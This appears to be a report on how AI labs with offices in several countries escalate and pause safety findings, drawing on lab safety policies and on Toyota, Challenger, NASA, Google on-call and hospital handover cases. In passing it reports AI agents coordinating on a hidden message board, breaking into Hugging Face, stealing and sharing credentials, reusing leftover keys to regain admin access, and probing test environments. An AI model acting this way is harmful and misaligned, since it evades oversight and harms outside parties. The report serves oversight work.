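Published policies give more detail on when a company would halt work than on who could order the halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 developers. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have both. Mistral is not among the 12. These conditions are of limited use to an engineer working late in London unless she also knows who can declare that they have been met.

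Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, the company's main advisory body, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to deploy it. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it has no veto. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, which limits its independence from them. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

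The framework includes a fast track for urgent cases, in which the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with company leaders. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. This could help an evaluator in London find out how her finding was handled, provided she knows a decision was made.

For the most dangerous models, those at the "Critical" level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Development pauses only if the company's leaders decide that the safeguards fall short. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a firmer commitment, saying the document had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached that level.

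OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might already have reached it. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework that day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

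Anthropic gives more formal power to a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on each risk report and on the plans that depend on it. This seems to give each of them a veto, but the procedure doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

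The two usually decide first and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. But they need explicit approval from both the board and the trust if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. A stronger check is sensible here because executives in a race with competitors have an obvious interest in that argument.

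Anthropic's duty to pause has become narrower. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version commits it to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Someone who asks for a pause outside those competitive situations therefore has to persuade the company, because the policy doesn't require one.

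Anthropic employees can anonymously report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to update the board every quarter. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations. This route is for breaches of the policy, but a monitor that stops after four hours may be dangerous without breaching it. A report also doesn't halt the work while Anthropic investigates.

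The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that could review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. The power to approve a response gives a council more authority than an advisory role would. But the framework listed the councils using "such as" and "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which one would decide in a given case. METR's comparison uses the later version 3.0, and these arrangements may have changed.

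None of these governance rules gives an office its own right to pause a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) comes closest to mentioning sites by dividing legal responsibility between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors also oversee the most serious risks for EU purposes, which gives them a reason to question decisions made in San Francisco. The framework doesn't specify whether they could block a release in Europe.

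On paper, all three companies centralize authority, though they may have unpublished rules that let local staff pause a run. Anthropic's July revision also shows a drawback of central authority for distant sites. The company used to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The policy doesn't require any of the 200 to work outside San Francisco, so a safety lead in Tokyo may have to rely on a decision without seeing all the evidence for it.

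### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The May framework describes procedures for deciding whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. It also mentions a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and agents misbehaving in a cybersecurity test could plausibly have fallen under either plan. A lack of night cover was not the obvious gap, since the framework also mentions a response service that is always available.

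In the August technical report, OpenAI said it was adding a procedure for misalignment to the response plan. The changes concern four things.

| Change | What OpenAI intends |
|---|---|
| Severity triggers | List the behaviours that staff must escalate, and the response to each level of severity |
| Escalation | Make sure that someone assesses and passes on what monitors or employees detect |
| Named teams | Specify which safety, security and other teams must take part |
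| Decision rights | Settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, contain a problem, notify outsiders and approve a restart |

The new rules' example triggers for escalation include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A secret message board would clearly count as unauthorised coordination, so the on-call staff who found one in June would have had to escalate it under these rules, even if they had not recognised by themselves that it was dangerous.

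Most of the procedure was still a plan in August. OpenAI wrote that it was developing the triggers and would identify the teams, but it did not publish the names or job titles of those who can order a restart. It also did not mention sites, so OpenAI's report does not show whether someone in London could end a run in San Francisco.

Staff also need a practical way to exercise their authority. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of computing job. Without such tools, a responder with full authority might spend an hour working out which of several hundred jobs to stop and who started them.

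One new rule was already in use. The most severe alerts, such as those for a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they may also end the experiment. In June, staff could let the run continue while unsure what the agents were doing, but that uncertainty is now a reason to pause.

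The 30-minute target for pausing starts when staff are paged. OpenAI aims to page them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity, so an hour could pass between the flag and the pause even if everyone meets the targets.

### When the expert is asleep

Suppose a severe alert arrives at 2 a.m. in San Francisco about a package server that only one engineer there fully understands. It is 10 a.m. in London, where a security engineer is on call but has never worked on that server.

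| Who responds | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|
| The expert wakes up and shows that the alert is false | The run continues |
| The expert wakes up but cannot tell | The responders pause the run by 2:30 |
| Only the London engineer answers, and she cannot tell | She pauses the run by 2:30, and it stays paused until somebody can assess it |
| Nobody answers | The run continues until somebody does |

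The default is most useful when only the London engineer answers. She only has to recognise that she can't rule out the danger. She doesn't have to understand the server or decide whether an expensive run matters more than a vague suspicion. Without the default, she would probably try to reach the expert, leave a message and wait while the agents kept working.

The weak point is an alert that nobody answers, because an expectation has no effect on people who don't know about the alert. OpenAI said in August that it was working on systems to end evaluations automatically if staff do not respond within a short time. Until such a system covers every run, the default depends on someone noticing the alert.

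Needless pauses waste computing time. Suppose a lab gets 30 severe alerts a month, spread evenly over the day, and 27 are false. The expert is unreachable for eight hours a night, which leaves ten alerts for the London engineer, nine of them false. If she can recognize three of the nine as false, she pauses six harmless runs and one dangerous one. Each pause lasts an average of four hours, until the expert is available, so the six needless ones waste 24 hours of computing, or $240,000 if an hour costs $10,000. The rule is worth this cost if stopping a real incident about four hours sooner saves more than $240,000. That seems likely for a break-in at another company, but unlikely for an agent that has filled up a disk.

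Better training for the London engineer would cut the cost. If she learned enough about the server to clear six of the nine false alerts, only three needless pauses would remain and the lab would save $120,000 a month. Spreading expertise between sites makes a cautious rule cheaper to follow. Without that training, managers who see six avoidable pauses a month will be tempted to weaken the rule.

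Half an hour can also be too long to decide on a pause. On July 11, agents uploaded a booby-trapped file to Hugging Face, obtained secret data three minutes later and shared the stolen passwords with other agents within half an hour of the upload. It was late Friday evening in San Francisco, early Saturday morning in London and Saturday afternoon in Tokyo, outside ordinary office hours at all three sites. An earlier alarm, as in OpenAI's replay, protects better than a faster decision on the day.

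In some of its tests, Anthropic now stops the task before alerting a person, instead of after. A new classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it detects this behaviour, it blocks the action and ends the task, even if nobody is awake. But the classifier covers only certain kinds of behaviour, and a person can notice a danger that its designers never thought of. A lab could sensibly use automatic stops for clear violations and a time limit for ambiguous alerts.

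A deadline also tempts a team to declare an alert false just before time runs out, so that its run can continue. Anthropic's reviewers have already dismissed correct flags without any such deadline. OpenAI requires responders to rule out danger "conclusively", but the people it pages include the research teams, who may have an interest in the answer. It would be safer to require that somebody outside the team running the experiment agree that the alert is false. A safety lead at another site would be a good person to give this second opinion, if she can see the evidence. It would also help to check a sample of dismissed alerts later.

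There is little public evidence on whether staff follow the rule. Staff promptly reviewed September's alert about internet access, which shows that someone was paying attention. It is weaker evidence that they follow the default, because unauthorised internet access is relatively easy to recognise. An alert that still puzzled everyone after half an hour would be a better test. Without revealing anything about its models, OpenAI could publish how many severe alerts it had each month, how many the responders cleared in time, how many led to a pause and how many nobody answered.

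### Toyota: a fault in Europe and a recall in America

Carmakers have dealt for much longer with faults that appear in one region and matter in another. On September 29, 2009, Toyota sent distributors in 31 European countries and Canada a repair procedure for accelerator pedals that could stick, according to the US Department of Transportation. The department found that Toyota also knew of complaints about sticking pedals in the United States. Toyota recalled about 2.3 million American vehicles on January 21, 2010, which was 114 days after it sent the repair procedure. American law requires a carmaker to notify the regulator within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. Toyota paid a fine of about $16.4 million without admitting that it broke this rule.

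Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, told Congress in February 2010 that a quality division in Japan had made all decisions on recalls. Jim Lentz, who ran Toyota's American sales company, testified that information had mostly flowed from regional markets to Japan and that Toyota had not shared it well around the world. American managers therefore could not order a recall and did not have full information about the European cases.

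In May 2011, a panel that Toyota had appointed under Rodney Slater, a former US transportation secretary, concluded that the company was too centralised globally and should move some authority to its regions. The panel also criticised Toyota for having North American sales, engineering and manufacturing report separately to Japan, which left nobody in charge of the region as a whole. By then Toyota had appointed a chief quality officer for each region and given regional staff a larger role in recall decisions. In 2013 it put Lentz in charge of its combined North American operations.

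Even with the power to order a recall, an American safety lead could have acted in September 2009 only if she had known what Toyota was telling its European distributors. Under a mixed design, either region could have suspended sales of cars with the suspect pedal, and Japan would have approved the repair before sales resumed. The suspension would have had to apply everywhere Toyota sold those cars, because a pause covering only Europe would have left them on sale in America. Likewise, a pause at an AI lab should normally cover a model version at every site that uses it.

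Organisation was only part of the reason for the delay. In a 2014 criminal settlement, Toyota admitted misleading American consumers and concealing information about sticking pedals. Five days before the recall, Irv Miller, a Toyota public affairs executive in the United States, wrote to a colleague that "the time to hide on this one is over". Miller could advise the company but had no power to order a recall. Giving the local office that power would have helped only if it had gone to someone like him rather than to a colleague who preferred to keep quiet.

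In Toyota's factories, by contrast, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to call the team leader, as Jeffrey Liker explains in *The Toyota Way* (2004). The production line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of its section, and then stops unless the leader has cancelled the call. OpenAI's pause rule is very similar, except that Toyota's line stops by itself if the team leader is away. Toyota had some reason to restrict authority over recalls more tightly, because a line stops for minutes and a recall can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Pausing an evaluation is much more like stopping the line than ordering a recall.

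### Challenger: who had to prove what

On the evening of January 27, 1986, managers and engineers at three sites discussed by telephone whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, joined from Utah, and NASA managers joined from the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The main published account of the call is the June 1986 report of the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers.

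Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber seals between the booster sections would be too stiff to work in the cold. On the coldest previous launch, the seals were at about 12°C, and hot gas leaked past some of them. The forecast was for temperatures well below freezing overnight. Thiokol recommended not launching unless the seals were at least as warm as on that previous launch.

NASA managers challenged the recommendation, pointing out that gas had also leaked on a much warmer launch, at about 24°C, so the data did not clearly show that cold was the cause. George Hardy, in Alabama, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. The company therefore had close to a veto as long as it held its position.

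Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. In Utah, two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, but nobody in Alabama or Florida could hear them. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch. Thiokol then came back on the line and told NASA that it had changed its recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, and all seven people on board died.

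Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly, but during the call the burden of proof shifted. Boisjoly testified that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund similarly told the commission that they had tried to prove the boosters wouldn't work and couldn't.

When data is inconclusive, the decision can depend entirely on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any chance of failure between 1% and 30%. Someone who launches only if the risk is shown to be below 1% will wait, while someone who waits only if it is shown to be above 30% will launch, even though both have read the same data correctly. The engineers had noticed a real danger but didn't have enough test data to measure it, and labs are often in the same position when they first see a new kind of behaviour.

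In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers largely followed the agency's procedures, after years in which damaged seals had come to seem acceptable. She disputes the simplest account, that they knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. The engineers' concerns did not meet the standard of numerical evidence that everyone was used to. If she is right, a different rule for handling weak evidence might have prevented the launch where better intentions would not have.

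A purely central design would have done no better. The two most senior officials responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never learned of Thiokol's objection, because managers below them considered it resolved. Under a mixed design, Thiokol could have put the launch on hold, and only a named official such as Moore could have lifted the hold. He would then at least have heard why the engineers were worried, and NASA would have had to show that the seals would work.

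A right to pause would still have failed if it had belonged to "Utah", because Thiokol's managers spoke for Utah, and they gave way. It would have had to belong to Boisjoly or another named engineer, under a rule that only the central official, not the engineer's own managers, could cancel the pause. Likewise, if a lab's London office can pause a run but the office's general manager can withdraw the pause under pressure from San Francisco, the engineer who saw the danger can only give advice.

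The comparison is limited because Thiokol was a separate company whose managers wanted to protect a valuable contract with NASA, and a lab's own office has no such contract to lose. The two-hour time difference between Utah and Florida mattered little, but because the discussion was held by telephone, people at one site could hide their disagreement from the others. When people at two sites discuss a pause, the engineer who raised the concern should stay on the call and say in her own words whether the answer satisfies her.

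Later in 1986, NASA gave safety staff a separate office that reported to its administrator, but the burden of proof had again fallen on engineers by the time the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. The board that investigated the accident found that engineers worried about wing damage had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. The new office had not been enough to make managers treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses this problem for severe alerts, but it does not cover an engineer's doubts about a release that no monitor has flagged.

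## Recording, handing over and confirming findings

When an engineer has doubts about a release but no monitor has raised an alarm, colleagues at other sites have only her account. A lab can use several practices to keep that account accurate and make sure somebody acts on it. No lab has published a test of these practices, so the evidence comes mostly from hospitals, NASA, an electronics company and the teams that keep Google's services running.

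### A one-page report and four severity levels

A standard report form answers the reader's likely questions in advance. Each question between London and San Francisco can add more than a day, so this saves a lot of time. The London engineer who found the short monitor log could fill in the form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What was seen | The monitor's log stops after four hours. I checked 12 tasks that ran longer, and it stopped in all 12. Logs attached. |
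| Model version | Release candidate 3, with the monitor installed last Monday |
| Confidence | 95% that the log always stops at hour four; 40% that the monitor also stops watching |
| Who else may be affected | Tokyo, which runs nine-hour tasks overnight; the release planned in ten days |
| Action asked | Monitor team: have a test agent try a harmless forbidden action in hour five, and tell me whether the alarm sounds |
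| Reply due | Acknowledgement by Tuesday 19:00 London (11:00 San Francisco); decision by Wednesday 11:00 London (03:00 San Francisco) |
| Severity | Level 2 |

She gives two confidence figures because she is nearly sure of what she saw but much less sure of what it means. She uses numbers because readers disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. She gives the deadlines in both cities' times because "the end of Tuesday" comes eight hours later in San Francisco than in London.

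The severity level fixes how fast people must respond and who decides. A lab could use four levels:

| Level | When it applies | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm is under way, or an agent has crossed a security boundary | Page someone at any hour; acknowledge within 15 minutes | Any on-call responder may pause the work |
| 2 | A safeguard may have failed on a model that is in use or due for release within two weeks | Acknowledge within 8 hours and decide within 24, including at weekends | The safeguard's owner and the release manager |
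| 3 | The finding could change a safety judgement, but no decision in the next two weeks depends on it | Reply within two working days | The team that owns the system |
| 4 | Something is odd but has no known effect on safety | Review weekly | Whoever reviews the register |

The short log belongs at level 2, although the engineer thinks the harmless explanation is more likely. The level should reflect the worst plausible explanation that nobody has ruled out. If the alarm sounds in hour five, the monitor team can lower the level. If it doesn't, and the records show that an agent did something forbidden while nobody was watching, the finding moves to level 1.

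Definitions need to be specific enough for every site to apply them the same way. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies interpret vague criteria for reporting incidents differently, and offices of the same company could easily do so too. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's book on running large online services, gives the simple tests used by its author's team. The team declares an incident if it needs a second team's help, customers can see the fault, or an hour of concentrated analysis hasn't solved the problem. The short log would qualify immediately because the London engineer needs the monitor team's help.

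Staff may rate findings too high or too low on a severity scale. They may mark routine findings as level 2 to get a quick answer, until recipients stop treating level 2 as urgent. Or they may choose level 3 for a serious finding because they don't want to bother anyone at the weekend. The recipient should be able to change the level, but should have to tell the sender why. A long form may also put people off reporting. A cost engineer who suspects a billing oddity won't spend half an hour filling in a form, so the lab should accept a report that gives only what she saw and the model version, and have the receiving team fill in the rest.

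### NASA's little-used database

A shared register collects findings from every site, so that an engineer in Tokyo can learn about a fault that colleagues in London reported months earlier. NASA has had an online register of lessons from its projects since 1994. *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2012) surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen managers had used the register, 12 had contributed to it and only six found it useful. One manager found nothing helpful in it but noted that "we were able to say that we had checked this box".

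NASA managers said the agency's lessons database was outdated, hard to use and full of lessons from projects unlike their own. Some preferred to share lessons through talks or technical reports. Writing lessons down was also extra work that no project budget covered, and teams broke up soon after launch. Only ten of the 28 managers knew that NASA required them to contribute.

NASA had also weakened its rules. Its policies of 2002 and 2005 required managers to record lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 they had to do so only at the end. On a long project, the people who made the early mistakes might have left by then. Each lesson also had to pass a committee at the local centre, checks for legal, patent and export problems, and a review at headquarters. That process may be acceptable for an archive, but it is too slow for a warning about Monday's release.

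More money did not produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, at $2,000 each. The Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five, at about $94,000 each. The comparison is rough because some of Glenn's money paid for work that served the whole agency. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory may have contributed more because it had its own process for recording lessons from all its projects, so its staff already had lessons to send.

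Encouragement and better software did not solve the problem either. In a 2009 letter, NASA's chief engineer urged teams to record lessons while their memories were fresh, but he later acknowledged that it had made no measurable difference. An earlier survey had found that only 23% of managers had ever entered anything in the lessons database, partly because they were reluctant to discuss mistakes, according to Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002). After that survey, NASA improved the search function, but ten years later most of the managers in the audit still did not find the database useful.

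The chief engineer still considered the database a worthwhile investment. The auditors measured how much people used it but did not count the accidents it prevented, so he could be right. The database cost $782,000 in 2011, and a single lesson that saved a spacecraft would have covered many years of that cost. The survey was also small, and 11 of the 28 managers came from the Californian laboratory.

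An AI lab's register could list the releases and permissions that depend on each safeguard, because the lab should not rely on busy people to search for findings. When the London engineer reported the short log, the register would notify the release manager in San Francisco and the team in Tokyo, even if she had never heard of either. The release form could show every open finding about the version being released, and the manager would have to mark each one as resolved or explain why he accepted the risk. He could still tick the box without thinking, but the form would show "log stops after four hours" beside it.

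This design depends on teams keeping the list of dependencies up to date. If nobody recorded that the Tokyo team used the monitor, that team would get no warning from the register. One way to check the list is to switch off a safeguard in a test environment and see which teams report problems.

### On call at two Google sites

A handover transfers open work and responsibility from one shift or site to the next. Google's *Being On-Call* explains how the company organises this for services such as Search and Gmail. One engineer answers alerts and another acts as backup. Because two engineers are on call at a time and each is on call for at most one week in four, a team at one site needs at least eight people.

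Two sites in suitable time zones can each cover about half the day, so nobody has to work at night. Google recommends at least six engineers at each site, so this arrangement needs 12 people instead of the eight needed at a single site. It also takes more coordination. In an AI lab, London could be on call from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and San Francisco from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m., local time, which would cover all 24 hours, though with some early mornings and late evenings.

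Google also limits each engineer to two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because it found that an incident takes an average of six hours to investigate, repair and write up. Engineers who get too little work lose touch with the system, so Google wants each of them on call at least once or twice a quarter. A safety lead in Sydney who sees one serious finding a year would need some other kind of practice.

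During an incident, staff keep updating a shared document and hand over command by phone or video. The outgoing commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the line until the successor firmly agrees. In Google's fictional example, the team starts looking for replacements at 5 p.m., holds a short call at 5:45 and hands over to its transatlantic colleagues at 6.

If each office works nine to five, London could hand over to San Francisco in this way. In the northern summer, San Francisco could then hand over to Tokyo, and Tokyo to London, with a call at each handover.

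Some experienced engineers advise against passing on-call work around the world. *Don't follow the sun*, an essay by someone who ran such a rota at Uber for several years, describes it as a solution that "appears to be working but never delivers the full requirements". *On-Call*, a later chapter from Google, addresses the objection from smaller firms that they don't have enough people or sites for the company's model.

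Google's account shows that the practice can work, but it doesn't compare two-site teams with single-site ones. It also deals mainly with outages, which are easier to recognise than many safety findings. An on-call rota ensures that somebody looks at an alert, but that person still needs to know what would make it serious, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed.

### What hospitals learned about handovers

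The best evidence on handovers comes from hospitals, where junior doctors pass their patients to colleagues at the end of each shift. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a standard method called I-PASS in nine children's hospitals or wards in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the five parts of a handover, which would also suit a safety finding:

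| Part | In a hospital | For the short monitor log |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Level 2 |
| Patient summary | What has happened and what treatment the patient is having | The log stopped at hour four in 12 of 12 tasks; cause unknown |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Run the hour-five test today |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do then | If the alarm stays silent, halt long tasks in Tokyo and call the release manager |
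| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor repeats the main points | The San Francisco engineer explains what she will do and why |

The researchers counted errors for six months before the hospitals introduced the method and for six months afterwards, at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Handovers took about 2.5 minutes per patient, almost the same as before.

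Two other results make it more likely that better handovers caused the improvement. Harm that no one could have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if the patients were similar in both periods. Errors in diagnosis fell by about a third, but medication errors did not fall significantly. If staff had become more careful in general, both would probably have fallen.

The study's main weakness is that it compared each hospital only with its own past, not with hospitals that had not introduced I-PASS, so another change during those months could have contributed to the results. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the hospital had already introduced I-PASS. The doctors who made the final classification did not, but two of them reviewing the same case initially agreed only about 70% of the time.

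Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this could have been chance. The hospital that improved most cut its rate from 54.0 to 29.8, and without it the overall reduction would have been about 17% instead of 23%. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, so better handovers evidently don't guarantee fewer errors.

A later project extended I-PASS to 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017, with outside coaches and monthly reviews of progress, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Handovers improved again, and doctors reported about half as many harmful events linked to them. The result is encouraging, but the doctors who reported the events were also using the new method.

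A lab that copied only the five headings would be copying just part of what the hospitals tested. Their programme also included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, and senior doctors who watched handovers and gave feedback. The researchers could not tell which parts mattered most. The doctors also spoke face to face, so the study doesn't show how well the method works by video or when the next shift reads a document hours later. When the receiver repeats the main points, the sender can notice a misunderstanding and correct it in time, but this is harder with a written handover.

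### Liaisons, exchanges and visits

Some knowledge is hard to record on any form. In *The search-transfer problem*, Hansen (1999) studied 120 projects to develop new products in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties between divisions, meaning infrequent and distant contact, helped project teams find useful knowledge elsewhere in the company. But they made it harder to transfer complex knowledge, which is difficult to write down or to understand on its own. Weak ties therefore sped up projects that needed simple knowledge and slowed down those that needed complex knowledge.

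The London cost engineer might learn who built the monitor through a weak tie, such as a colleague she met once at a conference. But to understand why the monitor behaves differently after four hours, she may need days of work with someone who knows the program well. A lab could therefore maintain weak ties among all its sites with a monthly call or short visits, and build strong ties only between sites that share a complicated safeguard.

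Hansen's later paper, *Knowledge Networks* (2002), studied the same company and the same number of projects. Teams got more knowledge from other divisions, and finished sooner, when they had short chains of contacts to divisions with related expertise. Having many contacts was not enough if the contacts lacked relevant knowledge. A lab that wants to connect its biological testers in London with colleagues abroad should put them in touch with other biologists, not just add them to a general mailing list.

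Both papers study one company and measure how fast it develops products. A product team knows that it needs help and looks for it, but an engineer with a safety finding may not realise that anyone else needs to know. An informal network may therefore help her less than it helped Hansen's project teams.

Gabriel Szulanski (1996) studied why good practices fail to spread within companies. He surveyed people involved in 122 attempts to transfer practices in eight firms. Three barriers mattered more than the resistance or lack of motivation that managers often blame: the recipients lacked the knowledge to use the practice, nobody fully understood why it worked, or the two units had a difficult relationship.

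Suppose San Francisco develops a better way to test monitors and Tokyo doesn't adopt it. Szulanski's evidence suggests that managers should check whether Tokyo has anyone who can run the test, and whether San Francisco has explained why each step is there, before they assume that Tokyo prefers its own methods. A two-month exchange could help with both problems and with a difficult relationship between the sites. But Szulanski relied on people's own accounts of the transfers, and they may have blamed a confusing practice rather than admit their own reluctance.

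Labs move people between teams for urgent reasons. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work. Anthropic did this to strengthen its defences, but engineers who return to their old teams also know whom to call about a weak safeguard. These contacts fade as people change jobs, so a lab that relies on one liaison between two sites can lose the connection if that person resigns.

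### Closing the loop

In closed-loop communication, the receiver repeats a message, as pilots do with air traffic controllers' instructions, and the sender confirms or corrects it. With a safety finding, the sender needs to know that the message arrived, that the recipient understood it and that the repair worked. A thumbs-up in a chat channel shows only that someone saw the message. A reply such as "You think the monitor may be blind after hour four and want us to test it today" shows the London engineer that her San Francisco colleagues have understood, while "Thanks, we'll fix the logging" shows her that they haven't.

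Confirming a repair means looking for places where it didn't work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down everything using the family of models involved, but on July 29 they found and shut down another version that was still getting a little traffic. Earlier, on July 19, agents running on a different model had found secret keys that previous agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A lab therefore needs someone to search for forgotten copies and leftover access after the responsible team reports that it has finished. Google's *Incident management guide* recommends agreed deadlines for follow-up work, which would at least prevent such a search from being postponed indefinitely in favor of new projects.

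Labs can measure how well the whole process works by recording when someone first saw a problem, when a person with authority made a decision, and when somebody confirmed the result. OpenAI's published dates allow a rough calculation:

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' first message on the board to the first known sighting by staff | May 12 to about May 26 | about 14 days |
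| Sighting to stopping the evaluations | About May 26 to July 19 | about 54 days |
| Stopping the evaluations to shutting down the last known version of the models | July 19 to July 29 | 10 days |

More than two-thirds of the 78 days passed between the sighting and the decision. This calculation is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because the break-in had not yet happened when staff saw the message board in May.

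An average can hide the worst delays. Suppose a lab receives ten findings, decides on eight within a day and still hasn't decided on the other two after 40 days. If it averages only the completed cases, it will report an average delay of a day or less. It should also publish the number and age of open findings, and give separate figures for each pair of sites. Otherwise quick decisions within San Francisco could hide slow ones between San Francisco and Tokyo.

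Staff tend to measure the delay from the first formal report, which makes it look shorter if somebody noticed the problem weeks earlier. To check the start time, an investigator could ask every site after each serious finding whether anyone had seen something similar before, and promise not to punish people who say yes.

### Practising with invented warnings

Real emergencies are too rare to show whether a procedure works, so some organisations rehearse. Google's engineers role-play incidents that colleagues elsewhere have already solved, and the company holds an annual exercise that tests its systems and staff over several days. Google's *Incident Response* recommends practising communication before an incident, so that people can concentrate on the technical problem during it. The Forum likewise thinks companies respond better if they have already tested their escalation procedures.

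For a lab with several sites, a useful drill would begin with an ordinary employee, because one that starts by paging the incident team would skip the steps where warnings are most easily lost. The organisers could put a harmless fault in a log that a London cost engineer reads, then time how long someone in San Francisco takes to decide what to do. They should run some drills on a Friday afternoon in San Francisco, when a message to London waits longest.

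A few successful drills prove little, and a lab would learn more from a failure in the first drill than from a dozen successes. If the right person receives a warning 80% of the time, the chance that five drills in a row all succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The lab would need 14 successes in a row, which would take just over a year at one drill a month, before the chance of them all succeeding fell below 5%.

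Drills can also do harm if staff start to assume that a strange log is a test. Organisers could reduce this risk by keeping drills rare and ending each one as soon as someone makes a decision. They also need a way to tell responders immediately whether an alert is part of a drill, in case a real alert arrives the same day.

### Automated monitoring and search

Labs increasingly use AI to find safety problems that people would miss. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning and actions, used to concentrate on internal coding but now also cover training and evaluations of its most capable models. OpenAI is also adding sensors on its computers, decoys that reveal intruders, and programs that regularly test whether its controls work. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of AI agents in 2026. Before that, it generally checked only a sample of evaluation records after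 the fact, which is one reason it initially missed the incidents it found in July.

Monitors raise false alarms, and they can detect only problems that appear in the data they receive. A monitor that reads an agent's records may detect an escape attempt, but those records won't include an engineer in Tokyo telling a colleague that something about the new model bothers her.

Search software could help by connecting reports from different sites. OpenAI's three sightings in May, June and July all involved the same package server, Artifactory. If staff had recorded each one, a program could have shown the July responders the two earlier reports as soon as they typed the server's name. OpenAI has not said whether such records existed or whether the responders could have searched them. The program would also have needed permission to search different teams' reports, which a lab with strict secrecy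 rules might not grant.

### What a summary can lose

AI can summarise and translate long reports for busy managers in other countries, but a summary may omit the detail that matters most. People make this mistake too. While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers prepared a slide on whether a piece of foam could have damaged its heat protection. The heading suggested that the test data were reassuring, but small type near the bottom showed that the foam was about 640 times larger than the pieces tested. The board that investigated the accident thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

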